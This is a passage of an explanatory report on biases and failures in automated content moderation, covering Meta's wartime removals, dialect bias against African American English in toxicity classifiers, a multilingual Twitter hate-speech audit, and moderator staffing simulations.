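In its reply to Human Rights Watch, Meta acknowledged that its temporary measures could unintentionally limit "harmless or even helpful content". It said it could not always review everything during a conflict, and that it allowed some hostage footage when the public interest outweighed the risk of harm. It confirmed that users outside the European Union could not appeal when it reduced a post's reach. The reply did not include error rates for Meta's software, which the company does not publish.

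### Footage that could be evidence

Some of the removed posts showed possible war crimes. Users told Human Rights Watch that Instagram had taken down a video that appeared to show Israeli soldiers humiliating and torturing Palestinians. Instagram had apparently applied its rule on nudity or sexual activity. Meta also removed pictures of dead and injured people in Gaza's hospitals for inciting violence. Instagram also removed evidence of crimes by Palestinian armed groups. Human Rights Watch reviewed more than 100 screenshots of removed Instagram posts that shared news reports on hostage videos released by Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Publishing such hostage videos is itself a serious violation of the laws of war.

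When a platform removes a video, investigators can lose the upload time, the account that posted it and the comments beneath it, as well as the images. These details can help establish where and when an attack happened and who filmed it. Groups such as the Syrian Archive, which collects and verifies footage of the war in Syria, save copies for this reason, but they can copy only what they find before a platform removes it. Automated removal leaves them less time, and software that removes every matching copy can delete duplicates they might otherwise have found.

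More accurate classifiers would solve only part of this problem. A video of an execution may break a reasonable rule on graphic violence and still be evidence in a trial, so a correct removal can do the same damage as a mistaken one. Human Rights Watch therefore recommended that Meta archive material that might be evidence and give investigators access to it while protecting users' privacy. Its study does not estimate how much evidence was lost, and outsiders cannot easily count videos that disappeared before anyone saved them.

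### The cut in automated enforcement

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would limit its automated systems mainly to illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. This reversed its approach of October 2023, when it accepted more false positives to miss fewer violations.

The effect on Arabic probably varied by rule. Meta's software still looks for severe violations, including terrorism, so it still checks posts that mention Hamas or call a listed person "shaheed". Meta reduced automated checks for hate speech. Arabic speakers may therefore see more abuse while still having harmless posts about armed groups removed. No published data show whether this has happened.

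SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, told the Oversight Board in 2025 that Meta's removal of two posts about Syria reflected a recurring pattern. Two posts are too few to tell whether such errors became more or less common after January. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has also been testing more advanced AI for enforcement. That would make it harder to attribute any later improvement to the cutback.

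Meta may have better figures. In its report on the second half of 2024, it wrote that it was compiling indicators of its accuracy under several policies, including the one on dangerous organisations, and planned to share them with the Board in confidence.

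## African American English and the cost of speaking a dialect

English has more training data than any other language, but moderation software handles some kinds of English better than others. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them speak it and some other people do. AAE has its own grammar and vocabulary. Speakers can leave out a form of "to be", as in "she at the library", or use two negatives for emphasis, as in "I ain't bothering nobody".

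Some everyday AAE phrases contain words that a classifier treats as insults. For example, "his ass" can mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

### The 2019 studies

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

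Neither collection recorded the dialect of a tweet, so the team estimated it from word use, with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from tweets with a known location in the United States. Blodgett's group matched each location with census data on the neighbourhood's racial make-up, and the model learned which words were typical of which population. For a new tweet, it estimates the probability that the text is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of mostly white neighbourhoods.

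The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely workers were to label it toxic. The correlation was 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the larger one. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so workers mostly associated AAE with rudeness rather than hatred.

The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets that were not in its training data. For each category, the figure below is the share of tweets labeled as something else that the classifier wrongly put in that category.

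| Collection | Wrongly classified as | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Smaller | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were in effect stricter with AAE tweets, which had more false positives, while white-aligned tweets had more misses. In the larger collection, these misses include spam that the classifier labeled as ordinary tweets.

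The 46.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier had three labels, so the figure includes tweets labelled as hate speech that it classified as merely offensive. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided the collection in the same way and found that workers had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, leaving only 49 labelled harmless. In the larger collection, about 29% of the AAE test tweets were labelled harmless, so its 26.0% is more reliable.

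The best-known result comes from running both classifiers on 56 million other tweets. On average, they gave AAE tweets a 38.7% chance of being offensive and a 24.6% chance of being abusive, about twice the 18.5% and 11.4% they gave white-aligned tweets. The team also tested 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, so it didn't have to guess race from vocabulary. Tweets by Black authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive as tweets by white authors.

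*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar pattern with five collections, including the two that Sap's team used. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each and compared tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE with tweets by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, AAE users' tweets received negative labels at a higher rate. One comparison showed no difference and one showed the reverse. In the widest gap, a classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the collections, but the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE users' tweets sexist almost twice as often.

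Both teams tested classifiers they had trained themselves, so their results show what a platform risked by training on the same data, but not how many AAE tweets Twitter removed.

### Whether a higher flag rate means more mistakes

A classifier can flag one group's posts more often without making more mistakes about them. The share of posts it flags depends on three quantities:

flag rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × prevalence

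Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both dialects. If 5% of posts in the first dialect and 20% in the second are harmful, it will flag 8.75% of posts in the first and 20% in the second. The second dialect's flag rate is more than twice as high, although the error rates are identical.

Nobody had labelled the 56 million tweets for toxicity, so the doubling in the 2019 study is only a difference in flag rates. Sap's team explicitly assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a real difference in the amount of abuse between the two sets of tweets.

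The classifier trained on the larger collection labeled 17.8% of the AAE users' tweets abusive and 8.0% of the others. The researchers who built that collection had estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Even if 3% of the AAE users' tweets were abusive and the classifier caught all of them, 14.8% of their tweets would still be false positives. For the two false-positive rates to be equal, more than 10% of the AAE users' tweets would have to be abusive. By this rough estimate, a real difference in abuse is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

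This argument depends on what counts as abuse. The collection's definition includes strongly impolite language, and if casual swearing qualifies, abusive tweets are much more common than 3%. A platform that bans swearing would be applying its rule correctly if it removed many of the flagged tweets. The unequal burden would come from the rule itself, as it did when Meta banned calling listed people "shaheed".

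The method of estimating dialect also affects the result, because some words both mark a tweet as AAE and raise its toxicity score. For example, a form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many African Americans use casually, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the other tweets. An AAE tweet without distinctive words may not be counted as AAE, so the sample probably overrepresents the tweets that classifiers are most likely to flag.

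Davidson's team therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets containing this word, and then only tweets with a common sexist insult. The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifiers trained on the two collections that Sap's team used labeled about 99% or more of these tweets hateful, offensive or abusive, whichever group had written them, so the burden fell on the people who used the word most.

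Later work has the same problem of unknown labels. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an open toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. Ghimire calculated false-positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so those rates are also flag rates.

### From labels to removals

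The bias can begin before anyone labels a tweet. Abuse is rare, so researchers often collect training data by searching for tweets that contain slurs or insults. The AAE tweets they find this way mostly contain strong language, so the training data includes few ordinary ones. In a combined collection of 134,457 texts described in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), 94% of the AAE texts were labeled toxic, compared with 36% of the standard English texts.

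Workers then label the tweets, often without seeing who wrote them or what they were replying to. According to Davidson's team, 48% of the workers who labelled the larger collection were in Venezuela, and the collection's creators did not consider whether those workers knew English well enough.

Training teaches the classifier to reproduce these labels. If most of the AAE examples are labeled toxic, the classifier can match the labels more often by raising the score of any text that looks like AAE. A platform that applies one threshold to everybody then removes more harmless AAE posts, even though it has no rule about dialect.

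Sap and colleagues tested the labelling step in an experiment with 1,351 tweets. They divided online workers into three groups. The first saw only the tweet, the second also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group rated every tweet. The table gives the share of ratings of AAE tweets that were a definite "yes".

| Information given to workers | Could offend someone | Offends me |
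|---|---:|---:|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions except the one from 26.9% to 23.2% were statistically significant. The experiment shows that workers' judgements depend on what they know about the author, but it doesn't show which judgements are correct. Some workers may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about 75% of all the workers were white.

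Workers' own beliefs matter less when they rate AAE posts than when they rate racist ones. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They rated AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so their beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in those ratings.

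Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so hiring more Black annotators might not correct the labels unless those annotators also know the dialect well. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative participants rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive than liberal participants did.

The 2021 study also compared Perspective API's scores with the participants' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of participants who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called this part a pilot.

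### Commercial services in 2024

The classifiers of 2019 are now obsolete. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services that websites could use to moderate comments. Between March and August 2024, they sent these services more than five million queries based on four existing collections of labelled English texts. The table covers two of the collections: HateXplain, which consists of short posts with explicit hate speech, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), in which much of the prejudice is only implied.

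| Service | HateXplain: false-positive rate | HateXplain: missed | SBIC: false-positive rate | SBIC: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

In HateXplain, even the most accurate service flagged 41% of the harmless posts. Ordinary comments are easier to judge than the posts in these collections, so error rates would probably be lower on a real website. The services made errors partly because they relied on the names of groups. They flagged neutral sentences containing words such as "gay" or "Jews" and missed insults that did not name the target.

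The researchers examined 928 false positives by hand to see how much dialect contributed. They attributed 7% of Amazon's and OpenAI's false positives to dialect, 6% of Microsoft's, 5% of Perspective's and 1% of Google's. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for a larger share for every service, up to 27%.

Even when a dialect accounts for a small share of all false positives, its speakers' harmless texts can be flagged much more often than average. If a dialect made up 2% of the harmless texts but 7% of the false positives, its false-positive rate would be 3.5 times the overall rate. Hartmann and colleagues did not publish error rates by dialect, so readers cannot tell from their study whether AAE speakers fared worse than others.

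### Paired tests in 2026

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown labels by writing the same message in two dialects. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this with requests to image generators, which use text filters to block harmful requests. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests from standard American English into AAE and four other varieties, then ran three filters on all the versions.

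| Filter | False-positive rate, standard English | False-positive rate, AAE | Recall, standard English | Recall, AAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

The two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, flagged more requests in AAE, both harmful and harmless, much as if their thresholds were lower for that dialect. OpenAI's service had almost no false positives in either dialect but missed slightly more harmful requests in AAE.

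To test whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard English requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, by a standard measure of similarity. The errors barely changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate. The filter gave a harmless request for a picture of a boy on a skateboard a score of 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in AAE.

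The results differed for other varieties of English. NSFW-T's false-positive rate was 43.8% for Chicano English, spoken in many Mexican American communities, but it hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English. OpenAI's service also missed more harmful requests in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect versions, which is the test's main weakness. In one harmful request, GPT-5.4 changed "exhausted" to "tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the dialect. The team translated every request back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning, but this does not show that an AAE speaker would have worded the requests that way. Requests for images also differ from social media posts, so the error rates do not apply directly to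 posts.

Language models increasingly do the work of older classifiers, and there is evidence of dialect bias in their training too. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, so that it learns to give answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for AAE texts than for mainstream white English ones, and often gave the AAE version a lower score. The study did not test moderation, so it does not show whether a language model trained this way would flag more harmless AAE posts.

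### Remedies and their effects

The most direct remedy is to correct the labels. Telling workers a post's dialect reduced "offensive" ratings in the 2019 experiment, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that this information can also strengthen workers' prejudices. Developers can also tell a language model to consider dialect when it judges a post. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes such instructions, which also cover the severity of the language, its target and the writer's intent. Testing them requires harmful AAE posts as well as harmless ones, to show whether the model also misses more abuse.

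In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues corrected labels automatically. They had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets that were labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or about 12%. This relabeling reduced false positives on AAE more than the other methods they tried, but F1 fell by about one point. Part of that fall may not be a real loss, because the test still used the original labels and would count some corrected decisions as mistakes.

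The other methods were meant to make a classifier ignore dialect without changing the labels. One removed training examples that were too easy to predict, and another trained the classifier to rely less on dialect. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting classifiers still flagged AAE disproportionately.

Xia and colleagues had somewhat more success with adversarial training. They trained a second program to guess a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of the text, while training the classifier to prevent correct guesses. With the larger collection, the share of AAE tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the smaller collection, that share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though there were few harmless AAE tweets to test on. They did not report how many more abusive AAE tweets the classifier missed.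 Removing more of the dialect information eventually made the classifier much worse at detecting hate speech, because some words indicate both dialect and hate speech.

Adding examples of the dialect worked best, at least in an artificial test. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter on standard English alone, its false-positive rates in the five other varieties differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When the other varieties made up 1% of the training data, or about 40 requests, the difference fell to 0.1 points, with almost no change in recall. Real posts would probably require many more examples, because the harmful requests in the test came from one collection and the harmless ones from another. The filter could therefore learn to tell the collections apart without learning what makes a request harmful.

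## One day of Twitter audited in eight languages

The dialect studies did not measure how often a system makes mistakes on the posts people normally write. Researchers can measure this by drawing posts at random, having native speakers judge each one, and comparing those judgements with what the platform and its software did.

In an audit of Twitter (now X) in eight languages, published in April 2026, Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months later. They also tested how well publicly available software could have found those tweets. The software did best in French and Spanish and worst in Turkish, with English fifth.

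### Drawing the sample

The audit started with all the tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. Another research group had saved each tweet roughly ten minutes after it appeared. Tonneau's team dropped the retweets, since they repeat someone else's words, and sorted the rest by the language label Twitter's software had assigned.

The team chose the most common languages for which a public hate speech dataset existed: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Together they made up 54% of original tweets. The team left out Japanese, the second most common language on Twitter, with 21%, because it had no such dataset. The sample also contains no language as poorly resourced as Burmese or Tigrinya, so it probably misses the widest gaps in accuracy.

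To compare countries that share a language, the researchers added tweets from users in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They inferred each user's country from the location in their profile. This worked for only about a quarter of users, so the country samples are less representative.

For each of these twelve groups, the team drew two samples:

- 30,000 tweets at random, which represent what people write
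- 15,000 tweets with a probability proportional to their early likes, replies, retweets and quotes, which approximate what people see.

This gave 540,000 tweets in total. The figures below come from the random samples unless they concern exposure.

### Labelling the tweets

Three native or near-native speakers labelled every tweet in their group as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed Twitter's rules from September 2022, under which a hateful tweet attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or gender, or incites violence against them. Offensive tweets, which Twitter allowed, contain insults or swearing that do not target people for such a characteristic.

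Annotators who read thousands of harmless tweets in a row can stop paying attention. The team therefore hid four known positive examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if an annotator missed any. Each tweet received the label that most annotators chose, but the study's first author also checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected some labels. This made the labels more consistent with the policy, but it also meant that one researcher made the final decision on these tweets in eight languages.

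The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label, so it is not comparable with the AfriHate figures, which are calculated as if random labelling would use all three labels equally. Chance agreement is very high here because almost all tweets are neutral. Two people who each called 94% of tweets neutral at random would agree about 89% of the time. In *HateDay*, the group's earlier study of the same day, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. A kappa of 0.50 could therefore mean that annotators agreed on most tweets but often disagreed on the few that might be hateful.

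### What had disappeared after five months

In February 2023 the team used Twitter's data service to check whether each tweet was still available. The team counted a tweet as removed if it had been deleted or Twitter had suspended its author. The service does not show whether Twitter or the author deleted a tweet.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Removed | Removed because the account was suspended |
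|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 181 | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Spanish | 97 | 17.5% | 6.2% |
| Arabic | 76 | 22.4% | 13.2% |
| German | 74 | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| English | 58 | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24.3% | 16.2% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| All eight | 706 | 20.4% | 8.6% |

Twitter itself therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets. A similar share of violent tweets, 12 of 60, were gone. By contrast, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content had disappeared, so Twitter could remove material at scale when it made the effort.

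Some tweets disappear regardless of their content, so the team used neutral tweets as a baseline. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweet, hateful tweets were about 3 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With more controls, the difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Scam accounts are often automated and easier to spot, but adjusting for signs of automation reduced the differences by only about a quarter.

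Twitter might have deleted the worst tweets in the ten minutes before collection. To check, the researchers searched the full day's tweets for nine phrases calling for the killing of a group, such as "exterminate muslims". They found 90 matches, of which five were real calls for violence. These five show that Twitter had not blocked even the most obvious phrases. The search's precision for violent hate was below 6%, which shows how badly a word list can perform.

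The removal rates look unequal across languages, but the sample is too small to confirm a difference. The English rate is based on 15 removed tweets and the Portuguese rate on three. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these counts overlap, at 16% to 38% for English and 3% to 24% for Portuguese. The team found no significant difference between languages in an overall test, but the test would probably have missed any gap smaller than about 18 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language.

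Fixing this problem with random sampling would require a lot of annotation. A study would need about 200 hateful tweets in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 20% and 10%. In Portuguese, about one tweet in 940 was hateful, so annotators would have to read nearly 190,000 tweets to find that many.

The audit also provides little information about wrongful removals, because the team did not check whether Twitter had good reason to act on the other tweets and accounts that disappeared. Arabic is the obvious language to check first, because Twitter had suspended 27% of the Arabic accounts in the sample, compared with 11% of the English and 2% of the Spanish ones. It had suspended only 12% of the accounts that posted hateful Arabic tweets. Spam accounts may explain much of this. Among accounts that posted neutral tweets in all eight languages,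 the suspended ones were typically new, had few followers and often posted scams. Without a review of the Arabic suspensions, nobody can tell how many of them affected ordinary users.

### Average precision

The second half of the audit tested classifiers on the same tweets. Precision and recall depend on the threshold, so the audit used average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds in one number.

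To calculate it, sort the tweets from the highest score to the lowest and read down the list. At each hateful tweet, note the precision so far, meaning the share of tweets read up to that point that are hateful. The average of these values is the average precision:

average precision = (sum of the precision at each hateful tweet) ÷ (number of hateful tweets)

Suppose a list of ten tweets has hateful ones in first, fourth and tenth place. The precision is 1/1 at the first hateful tweet, 2/4 at the second and 3/10 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.6. A perfect ranking, with all the hateful tweets at the top, scores 1.

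In a long list sorted at random, every stretch contains about the same share of hateful tweets as the whole, so the chance level of average precision equals the prevalence. If 0.25% of tweets are hateful, random sorting scores about 0.0025, and a score of 0.1 is 40 times better than chance, though it looks poor.

### The best classifier in each language

For each language, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers, without training them further. They also tested Perspective API, using its score for attacks on a person's identity, and it ranked first in all eight languages.

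| Language | Prevalence | Best average precision | Times better than chance (approx.) | Annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 85 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 195 | 0.38 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 | 0.62 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 55 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 | 0.43 |
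| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 | 0.65 |

Dividing the scores by the chance level changes the order. Portuguese moves to the top, and Indonesian overtakes English, French and German. Neither column gives a definitive ranking, because raw scores favour languages with more hate speech and the ratio favours those with less. But on both measures Turkish is last and Arabic does poorly, so differences in prevalence don't explain their low scores.

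Disagreement among annotators does not explain the Turkish result either. Turkish annotators agreed with each other the most and Spanish annotators the least, yet the Spanish score was 14 times the Turkish one. A simpler explanation is that Perspective API was never built for Turkish, which is not among the 18 languages listed in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service. Perspective API still beat the only open Turkish classifier the team could find.

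The English score shows that plentiful training data is not enough for a high score. Scores also varied among countries where English is widely used, from 0.05 in Nigeria and 0.07 in the United States to 0.28 in India. India scored higher partly because a larger share of its tweets was hateful.

### Why other tests give better results

*HateDay* compared the same classifiers on three kinds of data. Their average precision was 0.87 on HateCheck, 0.40 on academic datasets and 0.09 on random tweets. HateCheck is a functional test, a set of written cases that each check one ability, such as telling a slur from a quotation of it.

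Part of the gap arises because datasets built by searching for charged words contain a higher share of hate speech than random samples, which raises the score expected by chance. A random ranking of AfriHate's Amharic tweets would score about 0.45, higher than any system in the audit scored on random tweets.

Among the random tweets in *HateDay*, those that were offensive but not hateful were also between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. They contain many of the same swear words as hateful tweets, and on average they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each group of 20,000. Other high-scoring mistakes were tweets that quoted hate speech to question it, or replies that nobody could judge without the tweet above them.

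Academic datasets also differ from Twitter in the targets of hate. They contain relatively little hate aimed at political groups, which *HateDay* counted as hate speech and found to be common on Twitter. Across the twelve languages and countries, classifiers did better where the targets in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. This suggests that collecting more examples of the same kind may not help much, although twelve data points are too few to rule out other explanations. One is that hate speech was most prevalent in India, where the classifiers scored best, and higher prevalence raises the score expected by chance.

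Scores also depend on how researchers define hate. On the Nigerian sample in *HateDay*, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 0.31 and Perspective API scored 0.09. The classifier's developers had used labelling instructions similar to those in *HateDay*. The 2026 audit followed Twitter's narrower policy, which did not protect political groups. On those labels, Perspective API came first in Nigeria with only 0.05. The local classifier's advantage in *HateDay* may have come largely from sharing the test's definition of hate. The Nigerian samples also contained only a few dozen hateful tweets.

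### A large language model on the same tweets

The team also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released three years after the tweets were posted. They gave it a definition of hate speech and had it answer 1 for hate or 0 for anything else. These answers can't be ranked by score, so the researchers reported precision and recall instead of average precision. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets (high recall) but also flagged many that were not hateful (low precision).

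At a prevalence of 0.25%, a model that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would have a precision of 10%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it would need to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.2%.

The instructions may have made GPT-5.1 look less precise than it was. The researchers told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement. The researchers tried only one set of instructions, without examples. A narrower definition or a newer model might produce fewer false positives.

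### Why a poor classifier can still be useful

A classifier with an average precision of 0.1 can still help reviewers find hateful tweets. Across the eight random language samples, the 7,680 highest-scoring tweets (3.2% of 240,000) include about half of the 706 hateful ones. Reviewers who read only those tweets would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 340 if they read the same number at random.

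Both results can be true because they measure different things. Average precision falls when harmless tweets rank above hateful ones. There are 339 harmless tweets for every hateful one, so if even a few percent of them rank above the hateful ones, average precision is very low. A reviewer can reject those harmless tweets, though this takes some time.

How far down the list reviewers get depends on their number and the volume of tweets:

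p = (M × r × h) ÷ (k × V)

Here p is the share of a day's tweets that the staff can review, M is the number of moderators, r is how many tweets each reads per hour, h is the hours each works per day, k is how many moderators read each tweet, and V is the number of tweets per day.

For example, 100 moderators who each judge 100 tweets an hour can make 80,000 judgements in an 8-hour day. If three people must judge each tweet, they can cover 26,667 tweets, or 0.53% of the daily total in a language with 5 million tweets a day. The platform would need 600 moderators to read the top 3.2%, which contained half of the hateful tweets, or 200 if one judgement per tweet were enough.

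English had about 51 million original tweets that day, so the same 100 moderators would cover only 0.05% of them. Two languages with equally good classifiers and equally large teams can therefore get very different protection. With a worse classifier, reviewers also have to read more tweets to find the same share of hate speech. In *HateDay*, reading the top-ranked 10% of tweets would have uncovered 70% to 90% of the hate speech in most languages but only 40% in Turkish.

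### Simulating Twitter's own staff

The researchers then put Twitter's staffing into the formula. They took the number of moderators per language from a report the company had to publish under European Union law in 2023, and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. The report did not cover Indonesian or Turkish.

Each simulated list ranked tweets by combining the classifier's score with early engagement, so that reviewers would first see the hateful tweets likely to reach the most people. The ranking matters because engagement is very uneven. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets.

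In the six languages with known staffing, moderators working this way would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. The reductions would have been meaningful in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

This division came mainly from how many moderators each language had relative to its volume of tweets. Spanish had almost ten times as many tweets as German, and its moderators could reach only about 1% of the hateful ones, compared with about 25% in German. Classifier accuracy cannot explain the division, since the Spanish and Portuguese classifiers scored higher than those for English and German. Arabic speakers had both a weak classifier and too few moderators.

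To prevent 80% of the engagement in all eight languages, Twitter would have needed about 21,700 moderator positions. That would cost 7.9% of its 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. If one person judged each tweet instead of three, the cost would fall to 2.6%. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total because their classifiers rank tweets so poorly that staff would have to read many harmless ones. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue.

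These cost estimates are rough. An earlier version of the study put the figure for all eight languages at 2.9%, before the team changed the ranking formula and the wage data. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it before more people see it. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that Twitter employed too few people to protect speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, because the result is so close to zero that even large changes to the assumptions would not alter that conclusion.

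### Changes since 2022

The audit covers text posts from one day on Twitter, a company that no longer exists in the same form. Elon Musk bought it in late October 2022, after the tweets were posted but before the check in February 2023, and cut its moderation staff. Most removals probably happened in the first weeks, under the old team. Under Musk, Twitter also restored some suspended accounts, but the researchers found that these had posted only 69 of the sampled tweets, none of them hateful.

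X's rules have changed less than its staffing. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform*, X dropped its policies on election and crisis misinformation in 2023, and its ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people, but kept the core of its definition of hate speech.

More recent tests suggest that enforcement is still weak, although none of them used a random sample. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) reports that X enforced its own rules inconsistently against anti-Muslim posts. A World Jewish Congress study, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*, found that about 19% of reported antisemitic posts were removed, compared with about 18% of unreported ones. These rates are close to the 20%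 in the Twitter audit, but the studies' methods differ too much to show a trend.

Repeating the classifier tests will soon be harder because Perspective API closes at the end of December 2026. As of early December, existing users can still send it texts, but it stopped accepting new users in February and offers no help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by how they had used the service: 83 compared other systems with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

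Tonneau and colleagues published their tweet identifiers, labels and classifier scores, so others can recalculate the 2022 results. But from January 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to run the audit's best-performing classifier on new tweets. Future auditors would have to use different software, and they would need to run it on the 2022 sample as well to tell whether a change in the scores came from the software or from the tweets.

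## Testing five open systems in eleven languages

The random samples in the Twitter audit show how often software fails on ordinary posts, but they contain too few hateful tweets to show which kinds of sentence cause the failures in each language. Functional tests can show this because each case is written to check one ability.

In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues used two published sets of functional tests to compare five moderation systems in eleven languages. The two largest systems did much better than the rest in nine of the languages. They did little better than guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

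### Pairs that share a word

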